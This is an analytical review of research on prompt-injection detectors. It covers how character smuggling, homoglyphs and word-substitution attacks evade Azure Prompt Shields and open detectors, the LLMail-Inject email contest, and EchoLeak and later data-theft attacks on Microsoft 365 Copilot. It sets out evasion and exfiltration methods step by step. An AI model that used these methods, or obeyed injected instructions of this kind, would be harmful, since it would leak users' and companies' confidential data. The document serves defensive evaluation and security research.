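The twelve character edits mostly keep the wording and change how it is written. Some are easy to see, such as digits in place of letters, accents on vowels, upside-down text and randomly deleted letters. Others are nearly or completely invisible to a person, such as homoglyphs, which look almost the same as ordinary letters (the Cyrillic "а", for example), and zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen.

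A script applies the same edit to every text without using the detector's output, so this half of the study is closer to a static test of disguised texts than to an adaptive attack.

Two of the edits hide the entire instruction. Emoji smuggling stores it in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which version of the preceding symbol is displayed. Unicode tag smuggling uses another block of invisible characters, which has a counterpart for each basic Latin letter. According to Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, the detectors' tokenizers discard the hidden text before classification. Emoji smuggling evaded all six detectors every time. Tag smuggling evaded Azure's injection detector about half the time and the other injection detectors every time.

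A developer can block both smuggling methods with a few lines of code that strip or reject the invisible characters before the text reaches the detector or the model. This would help v2 in particular, because the two methods account for most of its 20.26% average evasion rate over the twelve character edits. The average over the other ten is about 4%.

Some edits made attacks easier to catch. v2 missed about 16% of unaltered attacks, but none of those with spaces between the letters or upside-down text. The effect was larger for v1, which missed about 62% of unaltered attacks and only 9% of the spaced ones. Both detectors probably treat strange characters as a sign of an attack. This may be sensible, since legitimate users rarely write upside-down text, but text copied from a badly converted PDF can also have gaps between its letters.

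Hackett and colleagues could have checked for this by applying the same edits to the 1,410 harmless texts in the test set. They used only the attacks, so the study has no false positive rates, with or without edits.

The spacing results also show that detectors with similar encoders can have different weaknesses. Prompt Guard 1, v1 and v2 are all fine-tuned from DeBERTa-family models, but spacing evaded Prompt Guard 1 every time, v1 9% of the time and v2 never. The most likely reason is that their makers used different training data, though Prompt Guard's multilingual base model also has a different tokenizer.

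### Ranking words and replacing them

The other eight techniques leave most of the text alone and change the words that most affect the detector's classification. Researchers had developed all eight to fool earlier text classifiers, and Hackett and colleagues ran them with the open-source library TextAttack.

Each technique starts by ranking the words. A simple way to do this is to delete one word at a time and record how far the detector's score falls:

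Iᵢ = s(x) − s(x without wᵢ)

Here s(x) is the score of the whole text, wᵢ is the word in position i, and Iᵢ is that word's influence on the verdict. Suppose a text scores 0.96, but 0.60 without "ignore" and 0.95 without "please". The influence of "ignore" is 0.36 and the influence of "please" is 0.01, so the attack alters "ignore" first. An attacker who has the model's weights can also estimate influence from gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each token.

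The attack then changes the top-ranked word and submits the new text. It is fully adaptive because it uses each result to choose the next change. It continues down the ranking until the detector labels the text harmless or no permitted changes remain, which can take many queries.

The techniques differ mainly in the changes they try. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose words that fit the context, while TextFooler looks for words with similar meanings. Alzantot keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones over several rounds. A few techniques misspell the important words instead of replacing them.

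### Which detector did best

The table gives the average evasion rate for each family of techniques and the share of unaltered attacks that each detector missed.

| Detector | Missed before any change | Evasion, character changes | Evasion, word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 41.08% | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.15% | 70.44% | 2.76% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 95.18% |
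| Protect AI v2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | 67.87% |
| Vijil | 0.92% | 87.95% | 14.76% |

The detectors' ranking depends on the attack, so a buyer who had seen only one of the two columns could easily have picked the wrong product. v2 was the best by a wide margin against character changes but fourth against word changes. Vijil was the worst against character changes but second against word changes, behind Prompt Guard 1.

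Word changes may rarely get past Prompt Guard 1 because it flags instructions in general, as its broad injection label and many false alarms suggest. Replacing a few words in an instruction would then not change the verdict. Protect AI's detectors are more selective about wording, which fits Li and Liu's finding that v2 relied heavily on trigger words. A synonym can replace a trigger word without changing the request.

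The order was different again for jailbreaks. Word changes evaded v1 on 24.36% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.18% of injections, and evaded Azure on 12.98% of jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks are longer and more complex, so each changed word matters less. Character changes still evaded Azure on 60.15% of jailbreaks and NeMo Guard on 72.54%.

An average over techniques also understates what a capable attacker can do, because the attacker can pick the best one. Azure's average evasion rate was 71.98%, which includes only 17.68% for upside-down text, but homoglyphs, reversed text and emoji smuggling each got every injection past it. BERT-Attack evaded v2 87.58% of the time. Prompt Guard 1 is the exception for altered words, since even the best of the eight techniques evaded it only 7.58% of the time.

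### How much of Azure's evasion rate the attacks caused

Azure caught 58.92% of the injections in their original form and missed the other 41.08%. The paper's attack success rate counts a missed injection as a success if Azure also labels the altered version harmless.

Subtracting the starting rate gives a rough estimate of what the edits added:

- Character changes: 71.98 − 41.08 = 30.9 percentage points
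- Word changes: 62.91 − 41.08 = 21.8 percentage points

Of every 100 injections that Azure would have caught unaltered, about 52 evaded it after character changes and about 37 after word changes. These are net figures, because some character changes also led Azure to catch attacks it had missed. For example, adding accents to vowels gave an evasion rate of 37.89%, slightly below the rate for unaltered injections.

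Even these estimates probably overstate the attacks' effect, because the baseline detection rates seem to come from a different set of texts. Prompt Guard 1's baseline is 99.85%, which matches 649 detections out of 650 but no whole number out of 476. The other injection baselines also fit 650, so the team appears to have measured the baselines before removing the 174 jailbreaks.

On that reading, Azure missed 267 of the 650. If all 174 removed texts were among those misses, it missed 93 of the remaining 476, or 20%. If it had caught all 174, it missed 267 of the 476, or 56%. The actual rate is probably towards the upper end, because Azure caught about 90% of the separate set of jailbreaks. If it caught the removed texts at the same rate, it missed about 52% of the unaltered injections. Character changes would then have added about 20 percentage points to the miss rate, and word changes about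 11.

The same correction matters even more for v1, whose 95.18% is the most striking number in the word column, because v1 caught only 38.31% of the attacks before the edits. It hardly matters for Vijil and Prompt Guard 1, which caught almost all the attacks before the edits, so the edits account for nearly all of their misses.

Azure's low starting rate may partly reflect the dataset. Microsoft built Prompt Shields to detect attempts to change a model's rules or hijack it through a document. A request for a fake news article does neither, so Azure could let it through and still be working as Microsoft intended.

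### Borrowing another detector's rankings

Azure Prompt Shields returns a label but no score, which makes it hard to rank a prompt's words by their influence on the label. Deleting one word from an obvious injection usually leaves the label unchanged, so most words appear to have no influence. The attack then changes words in a nearly arbitrary order.

Hackett and colleagues got around this by computing the ranking on v2, which anyone can download and get scores from. They then changed the words in that order and sent each altered text to Azure, needing only its usual label in return. With v2's ranking, BERT-Attack's evasion rate against Azure rose from 65.34% to 73.11%. Seven of the eight techniques worked better on injections, and six worked better on jailbreaks.

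The paper's "change" column gives relative changes, which can look larger than the absolute changes. BERT-Attack's rise of 7.8 percentage points is listed as 11.90%, because 7.8 is 11.9% of 65.34. The largest entry for jailbreaks is TextBugger's 33.33% improvement, from 11.54% to 15.38%, or from 9 successes to 12 out of 78. The one decline, listed as 18.18%, is from 11 successes to 9.

The injection results come from more texts and are more convincing. The average over the eight techniques rose 7 points, from 62.91% to about 70%. The paper gives two starting rates for TextBugger, 69.96% in the transfer table and 62.82% in the appendix. Only the lower rate is consistent with the overall average of 62.91%, so TextBugger probably gained 8 points from the borrowed ranking, not the 0.84 that the transfer table implies.

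A gain of 7 points is modest, but the method takes an attacker little effort. It also weakens the protection a vendor gets from hiding its scores, since an attacker can use a competitor's free detector instead. Hackett and colleagues list why the rankings transfer as an open question. The two detectors may have been trained on similar public examples, and so rely on similar words. The team tried only one pair of detectors and didn't compare v2's ranking with one from, say, a general-purpose classifier, which might have worked just as well.

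### Whether the altered prompts still worked

The team placed the detectors in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but reported only the detectors' verdicts in its tables. Hackett and colleagues state in the abstract that the attacks keep their "adversarial utility", but they write in the limitations section that the changes may weaken the original prompts, that they ran their own checks of whether altered prompts still functioned, and that the question needs more rigorous measurement. Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails*, a summary for a wider audience, omits these caveats and states that the transformed text has the same meaning for the model behind the detector.

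The paper's examples give reason to doubt that the altered prompts keep their original meaning. In one of the texts that got past Azure with a borrowed ranking, BERT-Attack changed "disregard" to "regard", so the prompt asked the model to respect its safety protocols. In another, it changed a request for "sensitive" information about a patient to one for "specific" information. The technique looks for words that fit the sentence, and an opposite often fits as well as a synonym. Both texts count as successful evasions, although the first has lost much of its force as an attack.

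Character changes preserve a text's meaning only if the target model can decode them. Large models read digits in place of letters fairly easily. Smuggled text is harder, because the tokenizer has to keep the invisible characters and the model has to decode them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tests whether models follow invisible instructions, nonetheless cites a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Unicode tags could carry hidden prompts into Microsoft Copilot and extract data. But a 100% evasion rate for emoji smuggling doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini would have obeyed any of those texts.

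Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors including v2 on texts altered with homoglyphs, zero-width characters and digits in place of letters. They deliberately counted only evasion and left out the protected model. They argue that an end-to-end rate mixes the detector's errors with the model's tendency to comply, which varies between applications. That is a good reason to measure evasion separately when comparing detectors, but a developer deciding how much protection a detector adds also needs to know how often the model complies with the texts that evade the detector.

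Later studies have measured whether disguised prompts still work on models, though not with the texts that Hackett and colleagues used. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) reports that prompts disguised with zero-width spaces, emojis or other encodings were detected 21.3% of the time and succeeded against the models 76.2% of the time. If both rates describe the same prompts, at least 55% of them escaped detection and also worked, since at most 45% were either detected or unsuccessful. The study used different detectors, but its disguises resemble Hackett and colleagues' character changes, which suggests that models can follow many prompts altered that way.

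In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and found a larger drawback for the attacker. Two small open models had to summarise emails and tables that ended with injected instructions. Where possible, a program checked whether an attack had worked, for example by looking for a planted link in the summary. Another language model judged the rest. Biswas also ran the models on the same documents without injections and subtracted any behaviour that appeared anyway.

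A separate program then rewrote the injections as innocent-looking prose, without access to the detectors' internals. The detectors missed close to 100% of the rewritten injections, but the rewriting also made the attacks less likely to succeed against the models. The original injections succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for those rewritten to pass v2 and 15.4% for those rewritten to pass Prompt Guard 2.

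These figures can be used to estimate roughly when disguising an injection helps the attacker. Let q be the share of undisguised injections that pass the detector. If passing and working are independent, the undisguised attack succeeds end to end at a rate of 0.385q. The rewritten attack succeeds at a rate of about 0.198 against v2, since nearly all rewritten injections pass. Rewriting therefore helps only if q is below 0.198/0.385, or about 51%. Against Prompt Guard 2, the threshold is 40%. If a detector already misses most injections, an attacker would do better to leave the text unchanged.

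Biswas's rewriting changes whole sentences, so these rates can't replace the ones missing from Hackett and colleagues' study. Single-word substitutions might weaken an attack less, or more when they reverse a key verb. The results do show that changes that help an attack evade a detector can also make the model less likely to obey it, which Jia and colleagues didn't find in their much smaller test. This trade-off can be avoided. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used a search that took the model's behaviour into account and reached more than 90% success with Protect AI's detector in place.

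Mindgard has released the original and altered versions of its prompts, so another team could run the altered ones against a set of models.

### Microsoft's reply

Mindgard's work on Azure began more than a year before the paper. *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes an early 2024 test of two filters in front of ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. AI Text Moderation blocks hate speech and other harmful content, and what Mindgard called Prompt Shield blocks attacks on the model. The prompt attacks in this test were all jailbreaks.

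Prompt Shield detected 89.03% of the unaltered jailbreaks. Four of the five character edits reduced detection by 78.24% to 100%, while seven word-based techniques reduced it by only 5.13% to 12.82%. Zero-width characters raised detection by 12.32%, the relative increase that would take it from 89.03% to 100%. In the later paper, zero-width characters similarly evaded Azure only 7.69% of the time on jailbreaks, but they evaded it 82.95% of the time on injections.

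The paper dates Mindgard's first contact with Microsoft to 4 March 2024, but Mindgard's earlier account shows that that contact concerned text moderation. Microsoft launched Prompt Shields in preview only on 28 March, when it renamed its existing jailbreak detector and added a check for indirect attacks (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). Mindgard reported the Prompt Shields weakness separately on 6 June.

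Microsoft closed the case on 18 June. It rated the issue moderate in severity and told Mindgard that its team was working on fixes for upcoming updates. Six days later, Mindgard published a notice, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024). By October, according to Mindgard, Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations", but Mindgard's account doesn't describe them or give new evasion rates.

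Hackett and colleagues don't date their Azure tests, so their 2025 results could describe the service before or after Microsoft's mitigations. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so they probably came after Microsoft's first reply, but they could have come before October. If the tests came after the mitigations, homoglyphs still had a 100% evasion rate. Otherwise, the figures describe a version that Microsoft has since changed.

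Microsoft has continued to develop Prompt Shields. *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* describes a detector that considers a prompt's context, which Microsoft credits with reducing false positives. The post also covers Spotlighting, announced at Microsoft's Build conference in 2025, which marks untrusted text so that the protected model can tell it apart from instructions. Spotlighting could reduce the harm from an injection that gets past the classifier, but it doesn't make the classifier better at reading altered characters.

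The team contacted the other four makers in March 2025. Meta closed its case in two days, and Nvidia, the last to finish, took until 3 April. All of them acknowledged the findings and agreed to publication. Hackett and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 15 April, which left the makers of the open detectors little time to retrain them.

### Protect AI's second detector and what followed

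Protect AI released v2 in April 2024, almost a year before it received the report, so the improvement over v1 wasn't a response to this study. The company explains in *NEW to LLM Guard* that users had told it about the shortcomings of v1, which had more than 4.1 million downloads. It assembled a new dataset of over 300,000 prompts and generated artificial examples to address the problems it had found. It also removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it thought a separate classifier should handle them.

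Protect AI reported that, on 20,000 prompts from outside the training data, v1 caught 99.6% of the attacks and v2 caught 99.74%, a difference that would have given customers little reason to upgrade. On Hackett and colleagues' prompts, before any alteration, v1 caught 38.31% and v2 caught 84.15%, so v2 missed about a quarter as many attacks as v1.

Training on new data evidently helped v2 detect unaltered attacks and, except for smuggling, attacks that used unusual characters. It helped much less with word changes. Their average evasion rate fell from 95.18% against v1 to 67.87% against v2, but v2 also missed far fewer attacks before the words were changed, so it had more detections to lose. Word changes added about 33 percentage points to v1's miss rate and about 52 to v2's.

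A lower threshold would probably not catch many of these attacks. Biswas found that v2 and Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero on average, for every type of attack with enough misses to measure. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many harmless texts. Biswas attributes the misses to a reliance on harmful-sounding content, because an injection with harmless wording inside an ordinary document often scores as low as the document itself. That explanation is consistent with the success of word changes, which remove incriminating words one at a time.

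Protect AI acknowledged Hackett and colleagues' findings on 31 March 2025. When it released v2, it had said that more accurate models, covering unusual cases and longer texts, would be available only to paying customers of its Layer product. The free models lost their maintainer after Palo Alto Networks bought the company. Anyone can still download both detectors, including attackers who want to rank words for use against Azure.

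## Microsoft's filters in an email contest and in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most of the altered injections that Hackett and colleagues sent to Azure Prompt Shields got through, but the team didn't report how often a model then obeyed them. Two other cases involving Microsoft's filters come closer to answering that question, because an email had to get past a filter and then make an assistant do something its user hadn't asked for. They are LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft helped run, and EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

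### What a contest email had to do

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a simulated assistant that answered a user's questions by reading stored emails, and that could also send email. Contestants wrote emails to this user. Their aim was to make the assistant send a set message to a set address. An email succeeded only if it passed five stages:

1. The assistant's search step retrieved it.
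2. The defence didn't flag it.
3. The assistant called its email-sending tool.
4. The outgoing message had the right address.
5. The outgoing message had the right content.

After each attempt, the contest website showed which stages the email had passed. Contestants never saw the assistant's replies. They had label-only access to the detector, meaning they learned only whether it had flagged an email. The website also showed when a flagged email had triggered the tool, which a real attacker would not know. There was no penalty for failed attempts. The organisers explained how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt and the tool's exact name.

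The contest had four levels. In the first, the user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them from the attacker. In the second, the user asked for a summary of ten. In the third and fourth, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker also had to write an email that the search step would retrieve. The fourth level was the closest to real data theft, because the attacker had to get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

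Each level paired two protected models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with five defences, for 40 combinations in total. The first defence was Prompt Shields. The second was TaskTracker, which looks for injections in the internal activations of a Phi model as it processes the email, even when GPT-4o-mini is the protected model. The third, the "LLM judge", was a general language model instructed to look for injections. The fourth was Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model but never blocks an email. The fifth combined the other four.

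The main phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. It drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams, with 621 registered participants.

### Emails that passed and emails that worked

The search step retrieved about 362,000 of these emails, and the defences let about half of them through. The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with the flagged emails, which allows a comparison that isn't possible in most studies of detectors.

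| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Address was also right | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| Content was also right | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

About 3,000 submissions (0.8%) passed all five stages. Measuring only evasion would have given a rate of about 50%.

Multiplying separate evasion and obedience rates would have overstated the attack's success. Across all retrieved emails, flagged or not, the assistant did exactly what the attacker wanted 6.7% of the time. Multiplying that by the 50% evasion rate gives an end-to-end success rate of about 3.4%, but the actual rate among retrieved emails was 0.8%, because the emails that got through mostly failed to make the assistant do what the attacker wanted.

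The defences flagged about 88% of the 24,400 emails that would have succeeded without a detector, which is encouraging for the defender.

Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. That is probably partly right, and Biswas found a similar trade-off when rewriting injections to look innocent. But the way the contest worked would have produced some of the gap anyway. Emails in the Spotlighting rounds always counted as unflagged, since no detector examined them, and Spotlighting makes the assistant less likely to obey. Some contestants sent harmless emails to see how a detector would react, and these passed without triggering anything. A team whose email worked on the assistant but kept getting flagged also had good reason to submit many variants, each of which added to the right-hand column.

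### Prompt Shields beside the other defences

Success rates per submission depend heavily on where teams spent their effort, so the organisers also calculated what share of the teams attempting a given combination eventually beat it. The first column below gives that share for the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. The second gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all levels. After the contest, the organisers reran the detectors on the 25,323 distinct emails from the main phase that had triggered the tool, and tested them for false positives on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

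| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts first | Attacks caught in the rerun | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

Prompt Shields ranked last on every measure of security. Fewer than 1% of all submissions in the contest succeeded, but 60% of the teams that tried to get a profit forecast past Prompt Shields eventually did. The second figure matters more to a company facing a patient attacker.

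The typical successful team probably needed well under the average of 89 attempts. The standard deviation is 426, so a few teams must have needed far more attempts than most. The average also excludes every team that gave up.

In the rerun, Abdelnabi and colleagues used settings at which Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and the LLM judge flagged none of the contest's harmless synthetic emails, so the comparison was even on that set. On the harder set of Enron emails, the judge flagged 5% and Prompt Shields flagged none. A lower threshold for Prompt Shields might therefore have narrowed the gap between the two on real email, but the threshold probably doesn't explain all 39 percentage points.

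Adding Prompt Shields to a stronger detector helped a little. In the rerun, it raised the LLM judge's detection rate from 99.4% to 99.6%, and that of a TaskTracker version built on the newer Phi-4 model from 88.1% to 92.4%. But the judge costs much more to run, and the full combination would have flagged one in ten ordinary Enron emails, which the organisers consider too many for a deployed product.

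Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to the nature of email. People routinely email each other instructions, and many winning entries read like a message from an impatient coworker, so a classifier that sees only the text has little to distinguish them from legitimate emails. The judge had information about the contest attackers' goal, or at least about the purpose of an injection, and could take into account who an instruction was meant for.

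Several of the organisers work at Microsoft, and they ranked its commercial product last, which makes the result more believable. Some of them also designed TaskTracker, which did better. The organisers released their code and the detectors' output on every submission, so outsiders can check the calculations but cannot rerun the Microsoft classifier, which was not released.

### The same filter in front of different models

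Attackers' success against systems protected by Prompt Shields depended on the underlying model. On the two-email level in the contest's second phase, 23 teams got past Prompt Shields and made Phi-3 carry out the injected request, but only six did so with GPT-4o-mini, according to the leaderboard pictured in the paper. Plain commands were often enough for Phi-3. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others, usually had to make the injected request look like part of the model's task.

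Attacks on Phi-3 almost never succeeded when it had ten emails to process and Spotlighting was on, but the low success rate may not mean that Spotlighting was a good defence. The organisers suspect that the model couldn't cope with the complicated formatting, in which case it would have handled legitimate requests badly too.

The organisers later replayed the contest's attacks on models that contestants had not targeted. GPT-4o called the tool in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting in about 23%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, called it in 32%, although its attack success rate had been below 5% on AgentDojo and other benchmarks with fixed attack templates. Newer models were harder to attack. When GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, without refining any that failed, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

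### A second round against repaired defences

Between phases, the organisers installed an updated Prompt Shields, revised the judge's instructions, gave TaskTracker newer models and stripped out the special markers that some teams had used to fake a new user message. They also added a blocklist that caught paraphrases of earlier attacks. The second phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and brought in another 218 participants and 90,916 submissions.

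Nobody beat the full set of defences when the model was GPT-4o-mini. Too many things had changed at once for the organisers to tell which change mattered most.

The rerun isolates the effect of updating the classifier. The update raised Prompt Shields' detection rate on main-phase attacks from 60.4% to 67.8%. On second-phase attacks, the updated version caught only 48.7%, and the old one 42.5%. The update's gain of about 7 percentage points on the old attacks was therefore smaller than the updated version's 19-point drop on the new ones. The blocklist had forced contestants to find new wording, so this drop may be steeper than a vendor would normally see in two months. TaskTracker's detection rates rose between the phases, and the judge's fell only to 96.5%.

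### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies were already using. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) showed that an outsider could steal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never opened it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal documents and followed the instructions in it. Copilot then put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

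Copilot had a classifier to stop such emails from reaching the language model. Microsoft calls this type of attack cross-prompt injection, and researchers usually call the filter the XPIA classifier. The email got past it because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The contestants in LLMail-Inject exploited the same weakness. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train on.

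Getting past the classifier was only the start. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, trace the other protections that had to fail:

- **Separation of sources:** Copilot put an outsider's email into the same context as internal files, so the email's instructions could refer to those files.
- **Link filter:** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
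- **Browser restrictions:** The page could load images only from approved addresses. One of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request, and so passed the data on.

Copilot also normally cites the documents it uses, which might have alerted the employee, but the email told it not to. If the browser restrictions had worked, the attacker could still have used an ordinary link, but the employee would have had to click it.

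For the attack to work, Copilot also had to retrieve the email, a step similar to the contest's first stage. Ravia's team wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a range of questions.

EchoLeak is a demonstration, so it has no success rate to compare with the contest's. Aim Security showed that the whole chain worked but didn't publish how many attempts it took or how often Copilot ignored the email. Reddy and Gujral take their account of the attack mainly from Aim's report, so their case study analyzes the attack independently but doesn't replicate it.

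Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had a fix running on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory's description of the flaw as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

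No customer is known to have lost data. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, and Reddy and Gujral found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside Aim's tests.

Reddy and Gujral describe two of Microsoft's changes. Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and companies can stop Copilot from using outside communications in some settings. Neither change requires recognising an injection.

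### Filters and fixed limits

A month after the advisory, Microsoft (2025) published a general account of its defences against indirect injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some attempts, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the language model does. Microsoft classes Prompt Shields and Spotlighting as probabilistic and prefers deterministic defences where possible. It considers the deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem.

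Microsoft says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections." It tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. Companies that use Copilot can restrict which files it may read. Microsoft blocks known routes for sending data out, such as the image trick that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported. It also requires a person's consent for some risky actions, so Copilot in Outlook can draft an email but the user has to send it. Microsoft compares these measures to the protections in ordinary software that make programming errors harder to exploit without removing the errors.

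The contest results support this sensible division of labour, since the classifier alone stopped only some of the attacks that worked. EchoLeak, however, defeated fixed rules as well as the classifier. The link filter missed the attacker's form of link every time, because its designers hadn't included it. A deterministic defence guarantees protection only in the cases its rule covers, and people who attack software are used to finding the gaps. But a gap in a rule can be closed for good once someone reports it, whereas Microsoft's update to the classifier caught only a few of the attacks that the old version had missed.

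Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. By that definition, text that only gets past Prompt Shields wouldn't qualify, though Microsoft did treat Mindgard's bypass as a moderate security issue.

The 2025 account describes two research projects that aim for stronger guarantees. FIDES applies information-flow control, a long-established method that tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. A set of design patterns, written with other companies and research institutes, limits what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. An agent built this way could still read a hostile email, but instructions in the email couldn't trigger certain actions.

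The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages in which the company had trained and tested the filter, warns that quality may vary in others, and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. A July 2025 version describes Spotlighting as an option that is off by default, so an Azure customer who enabled only the classifier would not have had the extra protection. By August 2026, Microsoft had renamed the wider service from Azure AI Content Safety to Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane.

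Microsoft's guidance for developers, online in June 2026, goes further than the product pages by advising organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Microsoft has not abandoned the filters, and wrote in a security post available in March 2026 that it was still adding protections to Copilot and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked.

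### Copilot in 2026

In January 2026 Microsoft patched the flaw behind Reprompt, an attack that stole data from the consumer version of Copilot after a single click. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak, disclosed in June, worked against the business version despite its additional guardrails. SearchLeak combined an injection with two conventional web flaws and could expose emails, security codes and files. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 6.5, citing the required click, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, judging that it needed no user interaction.

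Other attacks did more than steal data once. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, used a malicious document to open a live channel into a victim's Copilot session, which let an attacker send prompts, read the answers and choose what to ask next. This would remove one of the main handicaps attackers had in the email contest, where they could not see the assistant's replies. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let attackers plant instructions in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft patched it on its servers.

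Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. Documents made from that file can then carry them too. Microsoft had issued two fixes by the end of July 2026, but the underlying flaw remained.

The most direct follow-up to EchoLeak came from the same research team, which had moved to Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an unread email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of them. One again used an image address, but sent the data through Microsoft's Bing service. Another hid the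 data in a link inside a file that Copilot had created, and Microsoft's background processing opened the link. The third ran code in Copilot's sandbox, which Microsoft had documented as having no outside network access, but that restriction did not hold, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

These are selected successes, so they don't show how many injections Copilot's classifier normally stops. They do show that researchers could still get past it more than a year after EchoLeak, and doing so may be taking less effort. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the Cato team used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks.

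Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, but the file route stayed open until 11 November and the image route until 15 November. As with EchoLeak, the researchers know of no customer who lost data.

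## Automated search and human contestants against four detectors guarding AI agents

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues posted in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026, describes attacks on twelve defences, including four detectors: Protect AI's v2, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. It reports success rates, whereas the researchers who attacked Copilot published only the attempts that worked. Nasr's team put each detector in front of an AI agent and counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the injected task. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated search succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and in at least 90% against each of the others.

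Six of the 14 authors worked at Google, which makes both Model Armor and Gemini, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate Model Armor's failures.

### A search that learns from its failures

Each AgentDojo scenario pairs a user's task, such as finding out who is coming to a meeting, with an injected task, such as emailing a stranger. Nasr and colleagues used 80 such pairs from the benchmark's Slack, travel and workspace suites. They left out the banking suite, which they considered less realistic. For each pair, a program searched for a text that would make the agent do the injected task:

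1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads several earlier attempts and what happened to each, then writes new ones.
2. The program plants each new text in the agent's data and runs the agent with the detector switched on.
3. The program records the agent's output and tool calls, the detector's verdict and its confidence score.
4. A second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came.
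5. The program stores the results and picks some of the texts, both good ones and random ones, for the next round.

Most early attempts fail, so the program needs the rating to separate near misses from hopeless attempts. With only a success-or-failure result, it would be searching at random until its first success. The program also groups the stored texts by length and by how much they differ from each other, and keeps the best of each group so that it doesn't use its whole budget on variations of one idea.

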